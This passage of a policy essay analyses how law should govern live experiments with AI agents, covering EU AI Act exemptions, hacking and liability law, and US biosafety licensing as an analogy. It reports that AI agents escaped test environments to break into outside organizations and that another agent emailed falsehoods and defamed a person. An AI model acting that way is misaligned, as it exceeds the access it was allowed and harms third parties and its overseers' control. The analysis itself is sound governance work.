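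The Act regulates hobbyists most lightly. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The anonymous operator of the matplotlib agent might well have fallen under that exclusion. The exclusion leaves individuals freer than institutions, which is the opposite of the status-based rules people usually propose, though there are good reasons not to make everyone who tries an assistant at home comply with a product-safety law.

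### The research exemptions

The Act has two research exemptions, and neither mentions universities. A company can use them on the same terms as a professor.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models "specifically developed" and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. In the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this work must still comply with other EU law, including data protection law. The Article 2(8) exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

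That last sentence probably brings far fewer live experiments under the Act than it appears to, because "testing in real-world conditions" has the narrow meaning described above. An agent that loses the exemption also only becomes subject to the rest of the Act, which requires little of an agent that is not high-risk.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads Article 2(6) narrowly, because the words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that the system must have been custom-built for science and have no other use. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but a recital contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo therefore borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance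 a year, whereas product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its manufacture. On this analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how it misbehaves would count as scientific research, but finding a better way to train the next commercial model would not.

The analogy has problems, several of which Pistillo points out. Research can be large in scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law does not tie research to any scale. Purpose is also a poor guide, because purely scientific findings about AI often end up in products. If courts did adopt the requirement of controlled conditions, though, live experiments would be among the first to lose the exemption, even when their aims are scholarly, because the experimenter does not control the people and systems that the agents can reach.

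It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a research agent built on a commercial model, since the model itself was not made for research. Academic teams usually build their agents this way, as Shapira and colleagues did in *Agents of Chaos*. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks the "or" could mean that a custom-built system qualifies by itself. If so, the exemption would cover most university work on agents. If not, it would cover very little.

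### Do the exemptions shield OpenAI and Anthropic?

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties that do not depend on the high-risk list. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control over the model, and report serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand evaluations of such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, wherever the providers are based. Anthropic's first three incidents and the Hugging Face attack happened before that date, although the duties had already applied for almost a year.

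The AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Commission confirms only that it has sent the requests and is assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organizations based in the EU.

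The companies have a serious defence, because the incidents happened during tests and Article 2(8) exempts testing before market release from the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the open question in the case, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers such tests. The exemption does not extend to real-world testing, but the Commission may not be able to rely on that exception. The definition of real-world testing depends on the tester's intent, and an escape does not easily fit it because OpenAI meant to test its agents in a closed environment.

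In reply, the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That view concerns the provider's general precautions, which the exemption may not cover, rather than the test itself.

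Much may depend on which model was involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, was already a commercial product, so the testing did not come before its release. OpenAI could answer that it had never released the version with the filters off. The Commission's case looks weaker for the other model, which OpenAI had not released at all. The Commission might be able to use Pistillo's argument that a developer that builds a model into a system for its own use has put that system into service, even if no customer ever sees it. But the Act refers to own use "in the Union", and a hacking test in an American company's data centre is hard to describe that way. Pistillo accepts that whether the Act applies to internal use is an open question.

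Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation, built around a product's entry into the market, and these models did their damage without entering it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the legal powers exist but that the AI Office needs political backing and expertise to use them. Soares reports that, by Brussels' own account, OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required on the RubyGems incident.

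If the Commission wins, frontier developers will have to take more care with their tests. There would still be no legal limit on who may run a live experiment, because the duties apply to providers of very capable models. A university that rents the same model and runs a live experiment with it would not have those duties.

### Permission from the owner of the computer

In both the United States and Britain, the main restriction on agents that break into computers is ordinary hacking law. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 contains a similar offence. Under both laws, permission must come from whoever controls the computer, and a famous laboratory needs it as much as anyone else does.

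These laws were written on the assumption that a person meant to gain access. The law firm HSF Kramer analyses how the British act might apply to the Hugging Face attack and says the question of intent is untested. The basic offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorized. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's staff did not intend the access or know that it was unauthorized. Another offence, impairing a computer, can rest on recklessness, and its wording includes "causing an act to be done", which could describe launching an agent. HSF Kramer doubts that this is enough, because the recklessness concerns the harm that an unauthorized act may cause. The person must still know about the act, and someone who has no idea that the agent is attacking a third party does not know about it.

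American prosecutors would have a similar problem proving intent. Perversely, an operator that watches its agents less closely would be harder to convict, because it would know less about what they were doing. This protection would presumably shrink with each escape, as the organization would find it harder to claim surprise.

Victims may do better in the civil courts. An agent is not a legal person, so HSF Kramer expects any liability to fall on the people and organizations around it, under the usual tests of duty, breach and causation. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without knowing of it, but no court has settled whether this extends to an AI agent. The victim also has legal duties if an attacker gains access to personal data it holds. British and EU law generally gives it 72 hours to notify the regulator, even when the attacker was an agent in someone else's experiment.

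Since 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The work must be designed to avoid harm and serve mainly to make systems safer, but the researcher doesn't need a degree, an employer or a registration number. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the policy would be unlikely to cover an agent that broke into a company to find out how a test was scored.

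Hacking law does not cover most of the deliberate experiments. The Zurich researchers, the AI Village and the matplotlib agent may have broken a forum's rules or defamed someone, but they all used channels open to the public. For the charity agents, the most immediate legal obstacle in the United States might be fundraising law, since roughly 40 states require charities to register before asking residents for money.

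### American AI laws, lawsuits and bills

No federal statute requires a licence to build, test or run an AI agent, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's Senate Bill 53, the best-known state law on frontier AI, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, as Pistillo notes, assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. The computing threshold is a crude measure of hazard, while the revenue threshold reflects the developer's size. Neither determines who may experiment, since large developers may do so once they have completed the required paperwork and everyone else may do so without it.

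New York's RAISE Act comes closer to distinguishing between types of organization. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it nearer to California's law. The June exemption was based on an organization's status, but it only removed duties and gave nobody a right that others lacked. Because it covered only academic research, a university spin-off selling agents could not have used it. Its practical effect was likely to be small, since that version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, and probably no university has.

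After the summer's incidents, American authorities turned to general law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The claim concerns OpenAI's conduct. If a court accepts it, other developers and testers will have to ask what harms they could have foreseen, and the events of 2026 will make many more harms foreseeable.

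The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is again based on conduct but mostly does not extend to nonprofits. If Sage or a private university ran an identical experiment, the FTC would probably have no jurisdiction. American law therefore already treats experimenters differently by type of organization here, for reasons unrelated to AI.

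Congress has several relevant bills before it:

- A mandatory kill switch would be conduct-based, since any operator able to stop its agents could comply.
- Senator Mark Warner's proposed registry of agents would be status-based only if some kinds of organization could not register.
- The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act targets concealment, which is conduct, although researchers sometimes have honest reasons to conceal a bot.
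- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is hazard-based. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the closest to a licence, but it would control release, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Any of these bills that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

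### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of Article 60 for AI agents and no statute on frontier models. AISI tests models with their developers' consent, and a developer can decline or hand over a model late. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would turn the voluntary testing agreements into law and make AISI an independent body. Parliament has not passed such a law.

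The argument for a statute is that a company has the strongest reasons to keep testers out when its model is alarming or it is in a hurry, which is also when testing matters most. The argument against is that AISI has relied on goodwill to get unreleased models and have filters disabled, and a company compelled to give access may provide only what the law specifies. Britain is also a modest share of any developer's market, which limits how much it can demand alone.

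Most of this debate is about who must submit to testing rather than who may conduct it. A statute that gave AISI a right of access would effectively make it a licensed experimenter, with legal backing to run the most dangerous models with their filters off. AISI's incident in July suggests that such a law should also set rules for how the institute runs its tests, which AISI now largely decides for itself. A private evaluator in London would need the developer's cooperation to remove the filters, but it would not need government permission to run the same exercise on the open internet.

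## Why might permission depend on the kind of organization?

Rules based on an organization's status are attractive mainly because status is easier to check than competence. A regulator can find out in a few minutes whether an applicant is a university. Finding out whether the applicant can keep 20 agents under control might take weeks, and the regulator could still get it wrong. Supporters of status-based rules think some types of organization are more likely to have the things that matter, such as a security team, money to compensate victims or a known address.

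### Technical capacity

Running a live experiment well takes network monitoring, searchable logs and staff who can stop the experiment at any hour. AISI and Anthropic had much of this when their tests went wrong, but a hobbyist with a rented model may have none of it.

Organizations of the same type vary a lot in their capacity to run these experiments safely. One university department may have a professional security group, while another relies on a graduate student with administrator access. A small team can rent a monitored test environment. If the safeguards that matter are logs and an emergency stop, a regulator can ask for them directly, and checking that they exist is not much harder than checking an organization's charter.

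It is easier to check that an organization has safeguards than that its staff will use them. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alarm, and nobody at AISI was watching the exercise. The incidents of 2026 suggest that an organization's type is at best weak evidence of good judgement.

### Ability to pay for harm

The law already makes people pay for much of the harm they cause, and someone who expects to pay has a reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this reason can be too weak for people who are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay in full what a court would award against them.

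Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and the operator could remove the risk by spending $40,000 on better containment. The expected harm is $100,000, so the containment is worth buying. An operator with $10 million in assets would buy it, because it could lose the full $10 million. An operator with $1 million can lose only that $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 and it does better financially by not buying the containment. The same is true of any operator with less than $4 million, since 1% of its assets is less than $40,000.

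Operators with few assets also have an incentive to run experiments that should not happen. If no containment were available, an experiment worth $50,000 to its operator would cost outsiders $100,000 on average. The operator with $1 million would run it anyway, because it would expect to pay only $10,000.

The size of the problem depends on the liability rule. Suppose the $40,000 only halves the risk, to 0.5%. It is still worth spending, because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, where operators pay for any harm they cause, the spending lowers an operator's expected payment by 0.5% of its assets, so it is worthwhile only for operators with more than $8 million. Under a negligence rule, where operators pay only if they took too little care, the same $40,000 frees them from liability. This saves them the full 1% of their assets in expected payments, so $4 million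 is again enough. Shavell concludes that the problem is milder under negligence. That weakens the case for excluding poorer operators, provided that courts can define proper care, which they have not yet done for AI agents.

One remedy is to admit only operators with enough assets. Shavell calls this "undiscriminating in whom it excludes", because it keeps out people who would willingly pay the expected $100,000 but don't have $10 million. Selecting by type of organization is cruder still. A new nonprofit may own less than a hobbyist who has sold a company, and a rich company can put a risky project in a subsidiary with almost no assets. (Courts sometimes make the parent company pay anyway.)

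Compulsory insurance distinguishes better between operators if the insurer can see what precautions they take. The insurer would then charge an operator about $100,000 without the containment and very little with it, so the operator would buy the containment. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured operator has no financial reason to take care. Without insurance, it would have some reason, because its own $1 million would be at stake. An insurer could probably check whether a test machine is connected to the internet, but it would be much harder to check whether staff will respond to an alarm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that insurance requirements, like asset requirements, can keep out people with little money who ought to take part.

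A regulator could instead require containment before the experiment starts. This works equally well whether the operator is rich or poor, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, treats as one of regulation's main advantages over lawsuits. So the worry that some operators couldn't pay for the harm they cause is a good argument for setting a rule in advance, but it gives little reason to base that rule on the type of organization.

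### Someone to hold responsible

Victims can't easily recover damages from an operator they can't identify, even if the operator has assets. A university or company has a name and an address, and it will usually still exist when the case comes to court. Scott Shambaugh, for example, could not easily have sued the operator of the matplotlib agent, who was anonymous.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat anonymity and poverty as separate failures of liability, because poverty caps what a defendant pays, while a chance of escaping detection reduces the expected payment proportionally. Suppose that victims would trace a rich company's agents only one time in four. The company's expected liability in the earlier example falls from $100,000 to $25,000, which is less than the cost of containment, so it no longer has a financial reason to be careful,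 despite its wealth. Shavell explains that a court can in principle correct for this by multiplying the damages by four when a defendant is caught. A $40 million award might deter a large company, but it would make no difference to an operator who has only $1 million to lose.

Registration would deal with anonymity more directly. Any operator, including a private individual, could register their name with an authority and put contact details in the agents' messages. The rule would need to cover institutions too if outside researchers are right that OpenAI's agents were behind the RubyGems attack.

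These differences between organizations affect whether to regulate in advance or rely on liability afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell says the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. When operators are poor or anonymous, the second and third considerations support regulation. The first may support liability, at least for frontier developers, because they know their models better than a regulator does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. Even the organizations a regulator trusts most can therefore remain liable for harm after they receive permission to experiment.

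### Few enough licensees to supervise

A regulator with 20 inspectors, each able to make ten thorough visits a year, could visit each of 40 licensees five times a year. If 2,000 start-ups and hobbyists held licences, it could visit each only once a decade. Limited inspection capacity may be the best argument for a status-based rule, because it is a reason to keep the list of licensees short even if no type of organization is more careful than another.

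A hazard-based rule can also produce a short list. If only experiments with the most capable models and disabled filters required a licence, few applicants of any type would need one, and inspectors could ignore the charity agents. The number of licensees is a poor measure of the inspectors' workload. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one round of testing, so closely supervising even a single frontier developer would require several inspectors. A few large licensees may also share suppliers. Several developers had trouble in environments that Irregular built, and a regulator who treated those developers as independent would have underestimated the chance that they would fail together.

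### Ball and Ramakrishnan on regulating developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) begins its case for regulating AI by organization with the difficulty of writing rules about models. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which owed much of its ability to spending longer on each question. It also released a smaller version that was better at coding than many larger models, but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered.

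Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about uses burden huge numbers of harmless users. Under one Texas bill, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. They would rather base coverage on something that changes slowly and that a generalist can understand, such as a company's spending. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI.

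Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers come from how a company's activities fit together. A developer might leave an important algorithm poorly guarded, or run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than any one alone. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a regulator who examined only the models would have missed the shared software store, the impossible tasks and the alarm that staff dismissed. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous behaviour triggers regulation, developers will have a reason not to look for it.

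Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue for barring anyone from experimenting. Under their proposal, a company above the threshold takes on duties, which might range from publishing information to something like the oversight of a nuclear plant. A hobbyist who spends $200 a month takes on no duties and can keep experimenting. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold partly to spare start-ups and to avoid pushing the market towards a few large firms. A rule that let only large developers run live experiments would reverse their proposal by giving a privilege to the firms that it burdens.

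Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies. A status-based restriction also looks most useful in that situation. They say they have no very good answer to this problem. They think strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models might be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination.

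### Firms or activities in financial regulation

Financial regulators have argued for years about whether to regulate firms or their activities. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) defines the two approaches by what they constrain. An activity-based rule limits one activity regardless of what else the firm does, such as a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities within a firm. A bank's minimum capital requirement is the standard example, because it links how the bank funds itself to the riskiness of its loans.

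Activity-based rules make sense when an activity can cause trouble even if the firm doing it is sound, while entity-based rules address the danger that the firm itself will fail and its activities will fail too. Live experiments can go wrong in both ways. An agent in a well-run laboratory can still email lies to a stranger, and a rule about disclosure or message limits could apply to whoever sent the email. The dismissed alarms at OpenAI were a failure of the organization, and a rule about individual emails would not have helped.

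Entity-based regulation is easy to confuse with a status-based rule, but it requires much more information. To enforce a capital requirement, supervisors examine each bank's balance sheet rather than assume the bank is prudent. For agent experiments, a regulator would similarly examine a university's logs and find out who has the authority to stop a run. Under a purely status-based rule, the regulator would need to know only that the organization was a university.

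A diagram by IMF staff (2014) shows that each approach leaves a gap. If a rule covers only one type of firm (an entity-based rule), the activity can move to other types, and if it covers only one activity, the same firms can switch to another. For agents, duties that fall only on frontier developers would encourage them to hand experiments to contractors, while a rule that covers only experiments would encourage organizations to label their experiments as products. Borio and colleagues favour using both kinds of rule where one alone would leave a weakness. *Fintech regulation* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements, considers the slogan "same activity, same regulation" and finds a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules for technology companies that move into finance.

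After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which could place individual firms other than banks under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The council chose four, including the insurers AIG and MetLife, and later reversed all four decisions. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) recounts this history and argues that abandoning the supervision of individual firms was a serious mistake, because a firm's riskiness depends on how its activities interact.

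In 2019 the Financial Stability Oversight Council formally gave action on activities priority over action on individual firms, and in 2023 it dropped that priority. Its *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposes to restore it. The Council would consider a single firm only if action on activities had failed or could not work, and only after weighing costs and benefits. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) objects that this would erode the Council's power over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private equity firms. This dispute is mostly about which firms should carry extra duties, so it offers little direct support for reserving an activity for certain types of firm.

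### Status as a screening test

The benefit of deciding permission by type of organization depends on how well type predicts competence and on what the alternative is. Suppose 100 organizations want to run live experiments. Forty are established labs, of which 30 are competent. The other 60 are start-ups, small nonprofits and individuals, of which 30 are competent. A lab is therefore more likely to be competent (75% against 50%), but half of the competent applicants are not labs.

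Suppose 100 organizations apply, of which 60 are competent and 40 are incompetent, and a labs-only rule would admit 30 of the competent ones and 10 of the incompetent ones. If the regulator instead inspects all 100 and passes 80% of the competent applicants and 10% of the incompetent ones, it admits 48 competent organizations and 4 incompetent ones.

Let b be the benefit to society from each competent entrant, h the harm from each incompetent one, and c the cost of an inspection. The labs-only rule is worth 30b − 10h, while inspecting everyone is worth 48b − 4h − 100c. Inspection is better when

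48b − 4h − 100c > 30b − 10h,

which simplifies to

18b + 6h > 100c.

Inspecting everyone beats the labs-only rule if admitting 18 more competent entrants and six fewer incompetent ones is worth more than 100 inspections cost. If the benefit from each competent entrant (b) is $60,000 and the harm from each incompetent one (h) is $100,000, the gain is $1.68 million, so each inspection must cost less than $16,800.

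The regulator has other options, such as admitting the labs unchecked and inspecting everyone else. With the same values of b and h, the net benefit of each rule is:

| Rule | Competent admitted | Incompetent admitted | Inspection costs $10,000 | Inspection costs $15,000 | Inspection costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 60 | 40 | −$0.40m | −$0.40m | −$0.40m |
| Admit labs only, unchecked | 30 | 10 | $0.80m | $0.80m | $0.80m |
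| Inspect everyone | 48 | 4 | $1.48m | $0.98m | $0.48m |
| Admit labs unchecked, inspect the rest | 54 | 13 | $1.34m | $1.04m | $0.74m |
| Inspect labs, exclude the rest | 24 | 1 | $0.94m | $0.74m | $0.54m |

When inspections are cheap, it is best to inspect every organization. If an inspection costs $15,000, it is best to let labs run experiments without inspection and inspect the others, so the kind of organization is useful for deciding whom to inspect. Permitting only labs is best only when an inspection costs more than $19,000.

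The ranking changes when the experiments are more dangerous. If each incompetent entrant does $1 million of harm and an inspection costs $10,000, the only rule in the table that beats a total ban is to inspect the labs and exclude everyone else, which comes out $40,000 ahead. Inspecting outsiders as well would let in three incompetent ones, whose harm would outweigh the benefit from the 24 competent ones admitted with them. Admitting the labs without inspection would produce a net loss of $8.2 million. So there is a reasonable case for considering an organization's status in the most dangerous experiments, but only in addition to inspection.

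The result also depends on how accurate the inspections are. If they passed half of the competent applicants and a quarter of the incompetent ones, they would admit 30 and 10, the same as the labs-only rule, but the regulator would have paid for 100 inspections. Nobody knows how accurate real inspections of agent experiments would be. They might be inaccurate at first and improve with practice, or they might become less accurate as applicants learn what inspectors look for.

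The calculation leaves out how people would respond to each rule. A labs-only rule gives the 10 incompetent labs no reason to improve. Some outsiders would find a lab willing to let them use its name, and incompetent outsiders could do so as easily as competent ones.

### Incumbents, capture and self-assessment

Excluding the 30 competent outsiders in that example is a loss to society, but the labs may welcome it. Live experiments show a company how its agents behave among real people, which is useful to anyone who sells agents. A legal monopoly on that knowledge would help established companies stay ahead, as well as harming open research. Lists of eligible organizations also go out of date. A list drawn up in 2022 would have left out AISI, which Britain had not yet created.

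Defenders of a status-based rule can reply that inspections favour incumbents too. A $15,000 fee is far harder for a graduate student to pay than for OpenAI, and large companies can lobby for conditions that only they can afford. They are right, but a small team facing an inspection can at least raise money or ask for a cheaper procedure. If the law excludes its whole category, it can't get permission however safe it makes its experiment.

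Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without dishonesty. Toner and Fist name capture by powerful incumbents as a risk in their summary of a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI. The workshops had technical contributors from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The organizers probably could not have avoided relying on such people, because much of the expertise was in the companies. If only those companies could run live experiments, even less expertise would develop elsewhere, and a regulator would have fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

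The history of the Financial Stability Oversight Council suggests that firms will fight hard over who is on a regulator's list. MetLife sued over its designation, and Kress and colleagues trace the preference for activity-based rules to think tanks and the financial industry. Those firms wanted to avoid extra duties. If being listed conferred a privilege instead, listed firms would presumably lobby just as hard to stay on the list and keep others off.

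A rule that admitted only frontier developers would also leave them judging their own products. Toner and Fist, who call this "grading their own homework", suggest building expertise in government and supporting outside auditors. A law could go further and reserve the most sensitive experiments for organizations that sell no models. But these organizations can still depend on developers to varying degrees. Irregular's clients include the developers whose models it tests, AISI needs developers' cooperation to have filters disabled, and METR needs companies to keep inviting it in. A university team that rents an ordinary commercial model depends much less on developers' goodwill, so excluding universities would remove some of the testers who can most easily publish an unwelcome result.

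## How do biosafety rules decide which laboratories may handle dangerous pathogens?

In the United States, the health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. Anyone who wants to possess something on the list must register first. Registration amounts to a licence, because the government must approve it and can revoke it. The programme supervises companies as well as universities and the army, so a start-up with a dozen employees may work with the plague bacterium if it meets the programme's requirements.

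Congress ordered the scheme in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors charged him. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from the kind of laboratory most likely to qualify under a rule based on institutional status.

### How a laboratory gets permission

Suppose the start-up wants to develop a plague vaccine. It first looks up the bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, in *Select Agents and Toxins*, the Code of Federal Regulations' rules for agents that threaten human health. Plague is listed, along with anthrax, Ebola and several dozen others. Some toxins require registration only above a set quantity. A researcher can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only one milligram of botulinum toxin, which is far more poisonous. A laboratory with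 a weakened strain can ask the government to exclude that strain from the rules.

The start-up's legal form doesn't matter at this point. The definition of "entity" covers government agencies, academic institutions, companies, partnerships, societies, associations and any "sole proprietorship, or other legal entity". A private individual can also apply, although the drafters expected few would. No type of organization qualifies automatically.

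An organization's type affects who gets a background check. The FBI normally vets the organization and whoever owns or controls it, but government agencies and public universities are exempt from this step. At a private university or a charity, the FBI vets only managers with authority over the pathogens or the people who handle them. At a company, it also vets anyone who owns at least half the shares, so a start-up's main investor may need approval. These differences are fairly minor and affect only one of several checks.

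The start-up then names a responsible official, who answers for compliance and must have the authority to enforce it. The official must be physically present at the site and have every registered room inspected at least once a year. If the official leaves, the start-up must tell the government immediately, and it can keep working with the bacterium only if it appoints a government-approved successor.

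Every employee who could gain access to the bacterium needs individual approval as well. The FBI searches its records for anything that bars a person by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the FBI identified 18 such people that year, and 8,902 people held valid approval at year's end. A records search can't show whether someone is careless. The regulations separately require suitable education, training or experience, which the laboratory is presumably the first to judge.

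The company also writes three plans. The security plan covers theft and unauthorized access and must be based on a risk assessment of the site. The biosafety plan explains how to protect staff and the public from infection, with precautions that match the danger of the pathogen and its intended use. The incident response plan covers events such as a missing vial, a flood or a bomb threat. Staff must test all three plans with drills at least once a year.

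Inspectors then visit, and the programme issues a certificate if they are satisfied. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location and only the biological agents and activities it lists. The start-up needs approval before it adds a room, an agent or a new line of work, and inspectors can return without warning. A supplier may send plague bacteria only to a laboratory registered for plague, and the programme must authorize each shipment in advance.

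Plague belongs to Tier 1, the group of agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. The start-up therefore has to assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, keep assessing them afterwards, and train staff to report worrying behaviour, including their own. It needs at least three physical barriers and an alarm system. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they do. Smallpox requires a fourth barrier, a perimeter fence and staff with top-secret clearance. (In practice only one American laboratory, a government one in Atlanta, keeps smallpox, under an international arrangement.)

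A few experiments need separate approval no matter how good the laboratory is. These include making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors or vets might need, making synthetic or recombinant DNA that contains genes for the deadliest toxins, and combining the SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19. In 2024 the programme received two requests for this approval, both for work on botulinum toxin, and granted them.

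### Who is registered

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registrants. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and level 4 means maximum containment:

| Type of organization | Share of registrants | Number with level 3 laboratories | Number with level 4 laboratories | Access approvals for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 36% | 69 | 2 | 3,517 |
| State and local government | 29% | 65 | 0 | 972 |
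| Commercial | 17% | 16 | 0 | 1,221 |
| Federal government | 13% | 20 | 5 | 2,763 |
| Private nonprofit | 5% | 11 | 1 | 752 |

No company has a level 4 laboratory, although no rule in the programme forbids it. Such laboratories are presumably too expensive for most companies to build and guard. A rule based on hazard can therefore have much the same result as one based on an organization's status, while still allowing an unusual applicant to qualify.

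The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for each registrant. It can supervise registrants this closely because its short list of agents limits how many there are. The number of registrants may have fallen since, because three species of Brucella were removed from the list in January 2025. These were the agents that laboratories most often registered with the programme's health branch. Newer figures from the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) cover only inspection reports. The programme issued 164 in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days, despite a 43-day lapse in federal funding.

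Permission can take years. The programme considered 15 new applications in 2024 and approved seven, including one from 2019. Applicants withdrew two, and six were still waiting at the end of the year. For a start-up with limited cash, a wait of years could be as bad as a refusal.

### Laboratories outside the programme

Many dangerous pathogens, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, are not select agents. According to *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory biosafety beyond the Select Agent Program. Federal agencies have issued other policies and guidance, but these generally don't cover privately funded research.

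The best-known example is the NIH Guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, wrote for work with recombinant and synthetic genetic material. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all its work of this kind and set up a biosafety committee to review the experiments. If it breaks the guidelines, it can lose the funding. A company that relies on private investors can choose whether to follow them.

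According to a 2023 commentary in CalMatters, the biosafety levels in the federal handbook are only recommendations, and nobody knows how many laboratories ignore them, because laboratories don't have to report their work to a regulator.

Biosafety rules that are conditions of funding apply to laboratories based on where their money comes from, so they cover most universities but leave out many start-ups. This is probably because federal agencies could easily bind the people they paid, not because anyone trusted start-ups more. If governments attached conditions for agent experiments to research grants, they would similarly bind university teams but not OpenAI, Anthropic or hobbyists.

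People often illustrate the gap with a case in Reedley, California. In late 2022, a garden hose led a city code enforcement officer to an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that had been selling COVID-19 tests. Staff from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the Select Agent Program, identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels on vials. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) mentions HIV, tuberculosis and a freezer labelled "Ebola". Of these three, only Ebola is a select agent.

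CDC declined to test the samples. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party, objected because some vials were labelled COVID and SARS-CoV is a select agent. But the committee confused SARS-CoV, the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, with the ordinary COVID-19 virus. The select agent list covers SARS-CoV and certain hybrids, but not the ordinary COVID-19 virus. CDC told Newsweek that it had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own initiative. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that the committee ended its inquiry unable to answer essential questions about the danger.

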